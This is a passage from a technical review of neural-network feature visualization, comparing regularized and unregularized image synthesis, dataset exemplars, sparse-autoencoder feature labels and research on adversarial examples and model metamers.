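Each kind of prior exploits some difference between static and photographs. Frequency penalties rely on photographs having relatively little energy in fine detail. Blurring is one such penalty because it weakens high frequencies in the image more than low ones. A bilateral filter smooths mainly among pixels of similar color, so it preserves edges better than ordinary blurring.

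Transformation robustness relies on the fact that an object stays recognizable when it moves slightly. If τ is a random shift, rotation or change of scale, the search maximizes the average activation

E[s(τ(x))]

and a pattern that works only in one position adds little to it.

When the search adjusts Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, the image is

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where z is the list of coefficients, F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and w gives coarse waves more weight than fine ones. *Feature Visualization* does something similar for color. The red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together, so the method measures these correlations in the training set and corrects for them. Even this fairly light prior therefore contains some information about photographs.

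A trained generator contains far more information about natural images than a simple hand-designed prior does. The one that Nguyen and colleagues describe learned to reconstruct photographs from their activations in a later layer of CaffeNet. During the search for a code whose image strongly activates a chosen neuron, a penalty on large code values helps keep the image realistic. The method also worked for networks trained on other data, including classifiers of scenes and of activities in videos. Its images lacked variety, so a later version added noise at every step of the search.

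### MACO fixes the strength of every wave

The Fourier method worked on older classifiers but failed on larger ones because the weights in w no longer suppressed fine detail. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made ten images for each of the thousand output units of a vision transformer and found that the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do.

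Their method, MACO, writes each Fourier coefficient as

z = re^{iφ}

where the *magnitude* r is the strength of a wave and the *phase* φ is the position of its crests. MACO sets r for every wave to its average over ImageNet and never changes it. The search adjusts only φ. Every image therefore has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as an average photograph, and there is no penalty weight λ to choose. Fel and colleagues justify the choice by experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. They avoided generators deliberately, because with a generator they could not separate its contribution from that of the network under study.

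Tests of MACO on three networks, with 500 output units each, measured how close the images came to real ones. In the network's own intermediate activations, MACO's images were 19 to 40% closer to photographs of the intended class than the Fourier method's images were. On a standard measure of the distance between two whole sets of images, the improvement was only 2 to 8%. Six other classifiers assigned 48 to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20 to 64% for the Fourier method.

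Fel and colleagues then asked 174 people which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would activate an output unit more. The odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high for people who saw MACO's images of the unit as for people who saw no visualization. The older Fourier images made no significant difference. This is good evidence that MACO's images are legible, but the units stood for named classes such as "peacock" and "broccoli", so a participant who recognized the broccoli could answer without learning anything else about the unit.

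Keeping images close to photographs also had a drawback. When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's random cropping and its added noise, the average activation of the output units rose from about 5 to nearly 12, while the images became less natural. They warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose spectrum is unlike a photograph's. For example, MACO cannot draw fine, regular stripes across the whole frame, even for a unit that responds to nothing else, because nearly all the energy in such a pattern is at a few frequencies.

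### VITAL matches the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further, replacing activation maximization with a search for an image whose activations in several earlier layers are distributed like those of reference images. For an output unit, the references are random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

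To compare distributions, VITAL sorts the activations of a channel across all positions in the image. It does the same for each reference image and averages the sorted lists. The search then reduces

(1/n) Σₖ (z₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)²

where n is the number of positions, z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest activation in the new image, and r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest in the averaged list. Because sorting discards position, an ear may appear anywhere. But an image full of ears would have too many high activations in the ear channel, which the formula penalizes. This suppresses the repeated patterns that fill many older visualizations.

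On its own, this would bring back the problem of the bird and the branch, since the references contain backgrounds too. For hidden units, VITAL therefore multiplies each earlier activation by a relevance score, which is computed backward from the unit and estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's response. In an example for a unit that detects ears, one earlier channel responds strongly to the background but has low relevance to the ear unit, so VITAL gives it little weight. For hidden units, VITAL thus relies on the relevance scores, not on gradient ascent, to separate causes from correlates.

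Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, could name the class from the image. CLIP was right for 66.6% of the images that VITAL made from a classifier called ResNet50, compared with 12.9% for MACO, 6.7% for the Fourier method and 69.1% for real photographs. They also asked 58 people to rate how well an image fitted a word, rate how well it fitted patches that activate a hidden unit, and describe images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks.

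These results show that people and other networks can recognize what VITAL's images depict, but they are weaker evidence that the images show what the unit responds to. In the rating task for hidden units, images score higher when they resemble highly activating patches, and VITAL builds its images from such patches. An image that revealed a response missing from the patches would score worse. For output units, the references in the main experiments depend on the class label, not on the unit's behavior, so the image mainly shows which features the network computes from photographs of that class.

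Scores like these also vary with the set-up. Görgün and colleagues report that ResNet50 itself assigned only 29% of MACO's images to the intended class. Fel and colleagues found earlier that six other classifiers recognized 82 to 97% of the images MACO generated from a closely related network. The two teams used different image sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

### Tests on real neurons

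Neuroscience also provides supporting evidence. Idealized images can excite neurons in an animal's brain more than photographs do, and there would be no reason to expect this if the images reflected only the generator's training.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, tested this in six macaques, recording from the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. They used a generator that earlier researchers had used to visualize network units, but replaced gradient ascent with a genetic algorithm because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. They began with 40 random textures, showed each to the monkey for a tenth of a second, and counted the spikes at the recording site. They kept the generator's input codes for the ten most effective images and made 30 new codes by mixing and randomly altering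 them. They repeated this for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, and showed ordinary reference images in between.

Responses to the synthesized images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. The best synthesized image and the best reference image differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthesized image produced the stronger response in 24 of them. One site that preferred a photograph responded most to pictures of an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown. The natural images came from sets such as one of 108 and one of 2,550, and a larger collection might have contained an image that produced a stronger response. In CaffeNet, an artificial network, most of the images evolved by the same procedure activated their units more than any of 1.4 million photographs did.

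A strong response shows only that an image contains something the neuron responds to, so Ponce and colleagues also tested whether the synthesized images predicted responses to new photographs. They used activations in a classifier to find the photographs most similar to a synthesized image, the least similar, and some in between, then recorded the same neurons' responses to all of them. The synthesized images produced the strongest responses, followed by the most similar photographs. Each step down in similarity lowered the response by a median of about 6 to 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. But similarity was measured with a network, so the test doesn't show that a person could have made the same predictions by looking at the images.

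The researchers also tested the method on neurons in the primary visual cortex, where they already knew the answer. These neurons respond to edges at particular angles, which can be measured separately with striped patterns. The angles in the synthesized images matched those measurements with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairs, so the generator's training on photographs of objects had not hidden this simple preference.

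In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network that predicts activity in the primate visual system to design images for sites in V4, a middle stage of visual processing. The images drove the sites beyond naturally occurring levels of activity. This supports image synthesis as a way to find stimuli that produce strong responses, but it doesn't show that the synthesis needs a strong prior.

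When Ponce and colleagues repeated their search for the same neuron, the resulting images shared some features and differed in others. They do not claim to have found the single best image for any neuron, and they doubt that one always exists. Many of the images did not show recognizable objects. They suggest that these images may exaggerate a feature beyond anything the animal would normally see, which would make them more like caricatures than typical specimens.

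### What the generator adds

*Feature Visualization* itself raises the most serious objection to learned priors, which is that it may be unclear what in an image came from the network under study and what came from the prior. The bell pepper illustrated this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues have a partial answer. They trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with the color channels swapped and visualized its units with a generator, and the images came out in the swapped colors. They also found that the generator could produce blurry and cut-up images. So a generator can draw unnatural things when they activate the network's units. These results don't rule out the generator adding details that don't affect a unit's activation, such as the branch behind the bird.

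Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared two image generators on the same neurons. DeePSim, which Ponce's earlier work had used, tends to produce textures without whole objects. BigGAN produces photorealistic objects and has a much stronger prior. When Wang and Ponce used each generator to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce object-like pictures whatever the target was. In two macaques, they then ran searches with both generators side by side, guided by the same recording site, and kept 154 pairs of searches. They counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the site's firing rate.

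| Area of the visual cortex | Successful searches with DeePSim | Successful searches with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (middle) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The count slightly disadvantages BigGAN, because its images produced stronger responses at the start and so had less room to improve. But by the end, DeePSim's images produced stronger responses in V1 and V4, which suggests that BigGAN's stronger prior made it harder to find what those neurons respond to. In the late area, the final responses to the two kinds of image did not differ significantly.

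At one late site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both. Wang and Ponce think it responded to a curved edge that appears in both images and runs along the bird's neck in the BigGAN one. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image would probably have labeled the site "bird", although the rest of the bird and the grass seem to have come from the generator.

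Comparing images made with different priors can expose such additions, much as the Event Horizon Telescope project checked its pictures of black holes. But what the images share is not always easy to find. On one measure of image similarity, pairs from the same site scored 0.414 on average and pairs from different sites 0.397, a small but statistically significant difference. Wang and Ponce also cannot rule out that some sites respond to unrelated features, as polysemantic units do, in which case the two images might both be accurate yet have little in common.

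## The case for real examples from a dataset

The basic argument for dataset exemplars is that they are real images, so a viewer does not have to wonder whether a generator added part of the picture, such as the grass around a bird. They are also the kind of input the network processes. The method only selects images, although selecting the extremes is itself a kind of prior.

A dataset also lets researchers sample photographs at any level of activation, as Gorton did for curve detectors, whereas synthesis usually aims for the highest activation possible. They can count how often a unit responds, and how often the supposed feature is present when it does. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) included photographs only as a baseline, but found that they helped people predict a unit's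 response better than synthesized images did. Real examples are the usual evidence in work on language models, where gradient ascent is awkward because words are discrete and can't be changed gradually.

### From whole images to active patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and computes a separate list of activations for each one. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained SAEs on every layer of three such networks and labeled about 6,600 features by hand. The usual display, a few whole images with the highest activation, often didn't help them, because a feature in an early layer may be active in only a few patches, or even just one, which makes most of the image irrelevant. They added the images' class labels and the most active patches to the display, much as researchers studying language models highlight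 the most active words.

With the patches in view, the researchers could see that one feature in the earliest layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner sits inside a single patch. A feature a few layers later responds to the foreheads of many animals. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 people with no expertise in interpretability found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

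Some features were hard to put into words even when the patches clearly had something in common. In the middle layers, these included the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point of a perspective view. Cropped patches also don't show where in the image they came from, and some features respond to a fixed location regardless of what appears there. Averaging each feature's activation at every position over many images revealed these location-specific features.

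### From examples to a caption

Labeling thousands of features by hand is slow, and some SAEs have millions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and the largest had about 34 million features. At that scale a language model has to write the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A language model is given texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. To check the description, another language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

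A caption is convenient because people can search for it and quote it, but it leaves out some of what the examples show. *From Activation to Intervention* reports a test of how much. For each of 1,000 SAE features in a vision transformer, researchers picked five pairs of photographs that the network represents similarly but that activate the feature very differently. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, had to choose the photograph with the higher activation, using different kinds of evidence about the feature. Guessing gives 50%. These are the percentages of correct answers for a network called DINOv3:

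| Evidence given | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption written from the top images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| The top images themselves | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

Results for a second network, SigLIP 2, follow the same order. The same language model wrote the captions and took the test, so it did better with the images than with its own summary of them. Part of the difference may come from plain visual resemblance, which a caption can't convey. The images with low activation raised the score by another 2 to 7 points. They help because they can rule out some explanations of what the feature represents. For example, a row of birds with pale tails doesn't show whether the feature concerns the tail's color, its pose or the bird's flight, but birds that leave the feature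 inactive can eliminate some of these.

### One direction, several concepts

All these labels rest on the assumption that the top examples from another dataset would suggest much the same concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, using BERT, a language model from 2018. For each direction they studied in BERT's activations, they found the ten sentences in each of four collections that activated it most. People then read the sentences and looked for a pattern. The directions included 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences served as a control.

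The readers found patterns for 80% of the neurons, 82% of the random directions and 14% of the random sets. But the pattern often changed from one collection to another, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Two researchers who each had a different collection could have given the same neuron different labels that seemed equally clear.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result by the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrowness of ordinary text collections. The activation of a direction v is

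s(x) = v·a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations for sentence x, so the top ten sentences are the ones that lie farthest along v. Sentences from one collection resemble each other and occupy a limited region of the space. The ones at the far edge of that region often lie close together, and sentences that BERT places close together tend to have similar meanings. The top ten therefore look coherent for almost any v. Another collection occupies another region, and the sentences at its far edge have some other theme. A third cause is human error, since people occasionally find a pattern in sentences chosen at random.

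They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets. Some SAE features have passed a demanding version of this test. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet a feature they had labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" also responded to photographs of the bridge. In every language they tried, it was the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. But they chose this feature as an easy case, so its success doesn't show how many of the millions of other features would pass.

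### Random directions also look meaningful

The result for random directions in BERT had a precedent in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single neurons with random directions by finding the images that activated each most, among photographs or handwritten digits the network hadn't trained on. The top images seemed to belong together for random directions as well as for neurons. In a digit classifier, one random direction had its highest activations on digits with a loop at the lower left, much as one neuron had its highest on digits with a round stroke at the bottom. The results were similar in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

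Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons. They judged rows of images by eye, without scoring their coherence or including rows of random images as a control, so their evidence couldn't show that neurons and random directions in that space were equally meaningful.

Later work accepted part of the conclusion. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions, which need not line up with neurons. It does so partly because researchers had found directions with a consistent meaning in networks that process words, such as one that leads from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". However, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that individual units in image classifiers match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. According to *Toy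 Models of Superposition*, some researchers also answered skeptics by studying a few neurons in great detail, to establish beyond doubt that each detects one understandable property.

In the BERT study, neurons and random directions were about equally likely to produce a coherent set of top examples (80% and 82%), so coherence gives no reason to think that a neuron is special. It is much better evidence against pure chance, since random sets looked coherent only 14% of the time. These percentages are rough, because they come from 25 neurons and 33 directions, but the gap between 80% and 14% is unlikely to be an accident.

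Anthropic's interpretability team ran a different control in 2023, on a small one-layer language model. They shuffled the model's weights to destroy what it had learned, then trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word or word fragment. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of a context such as computer code, and the team couldn't make sense of them. The trained model's richer features therefore reflected its training, not only regularities in the text.

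### What the top examples leave out

A feature's top 20 examples may come from many thousands of times it was active. The feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" responds most strongly to mentions of the bridge and more weakly to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but objects in a heading that "A Feature Isn't Its Highest Activating Examples".

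Templeton and colleagues published random samples beside the top 20 examples. For four features, they also had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations each, on a scale from 0 (the text was unrelated to the label) to 3 (the highlighted words clearly fitted it). The strongest activations fitted the labels well, and the fit declined as activations weakened. They suggest several possible reasons for the decline. A weak activation may represent uncertainty about whether the concept is present, or it may represent a related idea. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only when activations are weak.

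The 2023 study of the one-layer model examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a computer can recognize without human judgment. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text and 81% of the text on which the feature was active. The share was 98% for the strongest activations but only 25% where the feature was barely active. Someone who saw only the top examples would have thought that the feature responded to nothing but Arabic script.

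For this feature, the mistake would not be serious. In a one-layer model, a feature's influence on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, and when the team weighted each occasion by its activation, most of the total came from Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues also report that setting very weak activations to zero often doesn't make the SAE's approximation much worse, and they don't expect such activations to mean much.

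Neurons are a harder case, because many that seem to have a single meaning in their top examples also respond to unrelated things at lower activations. To score neurons and SAE features fairly, the 2023 team sampled examples from 11 equal bands of activation, much as Gorton later did. An annotator who didn't know whether the examples came from a neuron or an SAE feature scored 412 bands. The score reflected, among other things, how confident the annotator was in an explanation and how well the examples in the band fitted it. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis.

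### False positives and misses

Sampling from every activation band reveals *false positives*, where a unit is active although the labeled concept is absent. The sample includes only inputs that activated the unit, so counting *misses*, where the concept is present but the unit stays inactive, requires a separate set of inputs that contain the concept.

Researchers can sometimes write their own examples to test what a feature represents. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in a short program, and on the same mistake in two other programming languages. It was inactive on a misspelled word in an English sentence, so "typo" was too broad a label. But "typo in code" was too narrow, since the feature also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. They settled on "errors in code", and noted that they hadn't shown that the feature covers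 all kinds of error.

Misses are hard to count for most features because it is hard to get a fair sample of texts about a concept. If the texts are written from a caption, a failure may also mean that the caption was wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid captions. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature, 10 of them among those that activate it most strongly, and asked it to write 10 similar ones. They then measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity (simpler than the information-theoretic measure of the same name).

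They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with real examples that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

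So most features with clear labels respond reliably, but about 6% miss at least half of the texts that look right for them. The true share could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded almost four-fifths of the features they sampled from this SAE. Those features were too rare or no longer responded when the example texts were shortened.

Average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. One known cause of misses is that a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics stays inactive on algebra when the SAE has a separate feature for algebra. The Arabic feature in the one-layer model missed the common prefix "al-" in several examples, and another Arabic feature responded in exactly those places. Such a miss is a fault in the label or the choice of unit, and doesn't mean that the network failed to represent the concept.

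### What more data cannot repair

Each of these remedies works only if the dataset contains an example that separates the possible explanations. If birds and branches always appear together in a collection, even random samples from every level of activation can't distinguish a feature for birds from one for branches.

Fine distinctions make such confusions common. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two SAE features that are active on nearly identical images and regions, although one concerns whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To tell such features apart, the researchers change the network's activations directly. If h is the list of activations for a patch, they replace it with

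h′ = h + (γ − 1)zₖdₖ

where zₖ is the activation of feature k, dₖ is its direction, and γ sets how much to strengthen or weaken it. A trained decoder then turns the altered activations back into an image. For the feature with the pale-tailed birds, strengthening it made the tail whiter and left the pose alone, which pointed to color.

Adding these images to the top- and low-activation photographs raised accuracy in seven of eight settings, but by no more than 1.8 points. Some details in the images may also come from the decoder's own training, which is the kind of problem exemplars were meant to avoid. When the researchers fed the images back into the network, a feature of a single patch had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

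Editing a photograph is simpler, as when Nguyen and colleagues erased a bird from its branch, but the edited photograph is no longer a real example from the dataset. A researcher who wants to separate features that always occur together has to use inputs made for the purpose, and so loses part of the appeal of real examples.

Exemplars also cannot show how a unit responds to inputs outside the dataset. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their analysis of the images that most activate a unit "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain". The adversarial examples in the same paper were very close to photographs in the dataset, but searching the dataset would not have found them.

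## The case for optimization without a prior

Defenders of unregularized visualization start from adversarial examples, which show that a network can respond strongly to images that no search of a dataset would find. They argue that if we want to know what a unit responds to, rather than what people can recognize, ruling out any image in advance can only hide part of the answer.

The argument has a simple formal version. The highest activation over all possible images is at least as high as the highest over any smaller set, such as the images a generator can make. A penalty has a similar effect. A search that maximizes s(x) − λR(x) stops where

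∇s(x) = λ∇R(x)

and unless both sides are zero, some small change to the image would still raise the activation. Only the penalty holds the image where it is. Raising λ can lower the activation of the best image or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The loss can be large: removing MACO's random cropping and noise more than doubled the average activation.

### Illustrations and traces

In 2020 Offert and Peter Bell developed this into a general thesis about pictures of networks. They use *perceptual topology* for the built-in tendencies that determine how a network can represent the visual world, and *perceptual bias* for the gap between those tendencies and how people assume the network sees. They argue that better training photographs would not remove perceptual bias, although critics of image classifiers mostly look for bias in those photographs.

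An unregularized visualization usually has no visible structure, which Offert and Bell attribute to networks' reliance on texture. Penalizing high frequencies restores structure, but the pictures still mix parts of different things, because a network spreads an object over many neurons and reuses those neurons for other objects. A trained generator restores whole objects, but only ones it can make. Each step adds something from outside the network, and Offert and Bell conclude that the more legible a visualization is, the less it shows of the network's perceptual topology. They regard such pictures as illustrations, not as traces in the way a photograph is a trace of what was in front of the camera.

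This argument is a persuasive warning about priors, but it goes too far if it means that less legible images are always closer to what a network represents. Random static is completely illegible and shows nothing about any network. An illegible image is closer only if its illegible patterns affect the network, and experiments are needed to establish that.

Offert and Bell still find legible pictures useful. Using random shifts and a total variation filter, they made images for the output units of InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and picked out some odd ones. The image for "fence" contained people behind the fence. They looked through the 1,300 training photographs for that class and found a few such scenes. They infer that a person behind a fence raises the classifier's score for "fence". They also gave Google's image search a training photograph in which the person was more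 prominent than the fence, and it returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing. They think Google's system probably has some connection with ImageNet, but nobody outside the company can check.

The image for "sunglass" mixed glasses with body parts and reflected landscapes, which Offert and Bell at first took for deserts. The training photographs included many close-ups of sunglasses that reflected their surroundings, but the deserts proved to be an illusion. The visualization had led Offert and Bell to both a real bias in the dataset and a detail they had imagined, and they needed the photographs to distinguish the two.

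### Why the search ends in static

An adversarial example comes from almost the same procedure as an unregularized visualization of an output unit. Both follow the gradient to raise the activation of an output unit, which in an attack is the unit for a wrong class. The attacker starts from a photograph instead of noise and, after each step, pulls the image back so that no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount ε.

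Both searches find fine-grained patterns because many small changes add up. Near a given image, the activation is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, where the weights wᵢ are the entries of the gradient. Changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight raises the activation by about

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

With about 150,000 pixel values, this sum can be large even when ε is too small to notice. The formula doesn't favor similar changes to neighboring pixels, so the result looks like static wherever the weights alternate in sign.

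Even a search without a prior depends on an assumption, because the researcher has to choose a measure of distance to define "a small step". Under the formula above, a step is small if no single pixel changes much. According to *Feature Visualization*, this measure increases high-frequency patterns, whereas the Fourier method reduces them.

Superposition may explain why the patterns look so unlike anything the unit is supposed to detect. Suppose that a layer stores each feature i as a direction vᵢ of length 1, with strength aᵢ. Reading off feature j gives

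aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum is interference from features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. An ordinary photograph activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. A search can instead activate many features slightly, choosing those that overlap with the target. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks look like noise because the features they activate have nothing in common apart from this overlap.

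Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using small networks whose feature directions they could read off directly. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between these directions, then compared it with the attacks that gradient search found. The average match was between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Attacks on vision transformers with a deliberately narrow layer also had the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

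If interference also fills unregularized visualizations with static, the static does reflect something real about the network, but mostly which other features overlap with the unit's feature. It provides little evidence about that feature itself.

### Learning from patterns that people cannot see

Such patterns might still play no part in how a network classifies photographs. The best evidence that they do comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

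E[y·f(x)] > 0

It is *robustly useful* if this remains true after an adversary has made the worst change δ from a permitted set of small changes:

E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* passes the first test and fails the second. People decide which changes count as small, so the distinction depends on human perception as well as the data.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "frog". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

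| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, each class moved to one fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the training set for the last row, every picture was labeled as something other than what it visibly showed, and every picture labeled "frog" showed a dog. A network that had learned from the visible content would have called dogs frogs and scored below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers use any predictive pattern, whether or not people can perceive it. They add that priors in visualizations "hide features that are 'meaningful' and predictive to standard models".

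The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two of the commenters were skeptical at first but independently reproduced the experiment. One of them, Goh, asked in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) whether the alterations contained faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier limited to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs after training on the set with random classes, so such traces explain part of that result. After training on the set with fixed classes, it reached only 6.8%, which is below chance, so the traces do not explain the more striking result from that set.

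Another commenter, Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect from unaltered photographs that were all mislabeled, and regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), replying for the original team in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the comparison. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the association from that mistake. The team argues that the second network in both experiments inherits cues that work on real photographs, because otherwise it would fail the final test.

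The cues may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Language models can also learn from inputs that people find unreadable. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) replaced each instruction in a small training set with an unreadable equivalent found by a search. Three models tuned on the unreadable version won 47% to 52% of head-to-head comparisons against the same models tuned on the original. The models seem to filter out the irrelevant fragments and infer the meaning from the rest, so the unreadable text still contained traces of the readable text.

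### Images that a network treats as the same

Unregularized visualizations maximize an activation. Researchers can instead look for images that a network cannot distinguish from a given photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these images *model metamers* in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The name comes from the study of color, where metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people.

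To make one, they recorded the activations a(x₀) of a whole stage of the network for a photograph x₀. They then started from white noise and changed the image x step by step to reduce the distance

‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

Each stage of a network works only from the output of earlier stages, so if a generated image produces the same activations as the original at one stage, it does so at all later stages too, and the network gives the same answer for both images. Feather and colleagues used no prior because one would have hidden the differences they were looking for. They kept a generated image only if the network put it in the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of photographs match each other.

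Groups of about 20 people then sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognize metamers from early stages, but for the last stages of ten standard classifiers they did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave the same result, as did speech recognizers, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise. Training networks on images that reduce their reliance on texture made no difference. This suggests that texture does not fully explain illegible pictures, although Offert and Bell's account might lead one to expect that it does.

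One objection to unregularized visualizations is that they can produce abnormal activation levels. Metamers avoid this problem at the matched stage because their activations there match those produced by a real photograph, although earlier stages may respond quite differently to the two images.

But each metamer is one sample from a large set that includes the original photograph, and the search method affects which samples are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that finds images much farther from the original than ordinary metamers are. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized these images far more often than ordinary metamers. A standard network evidently responds to both readable and unreadable images as it does to the photograph. An unreadable metamer therefore proves that the network is insensitive to differences that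 matter to people, but it is only one of many images that match what the network has kept.

### Quirks of a single network

Opponents of unregularized images accept that the static in them activates the unit but think it is irrelevant. *Feature Visualization* compares the high-frequency patterns to cheating, because they activate neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. On this view, someone who wants to know how a classifier handles photographs of animals would learn little from these patterns.

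Some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one network and contain nothing useful for classifying photographs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) designed attacks to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still classified the images correctly. The attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabeling experiment with these attacks, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features.

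Attacks exploit such flaws less often when they are allowed to change the image more. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and checked whether each successful attack also changed the output of four copies trained from different random starting weights. When each pixel could change by at most 3 brightness levels out of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks had almost no effect on the copies. At 8 levels, the share was 0.2%. An unregularized visualization has no such limit, so it may consist mostly of patterns that other networks share. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment attacked class outputs and didn't visualize hidden units.

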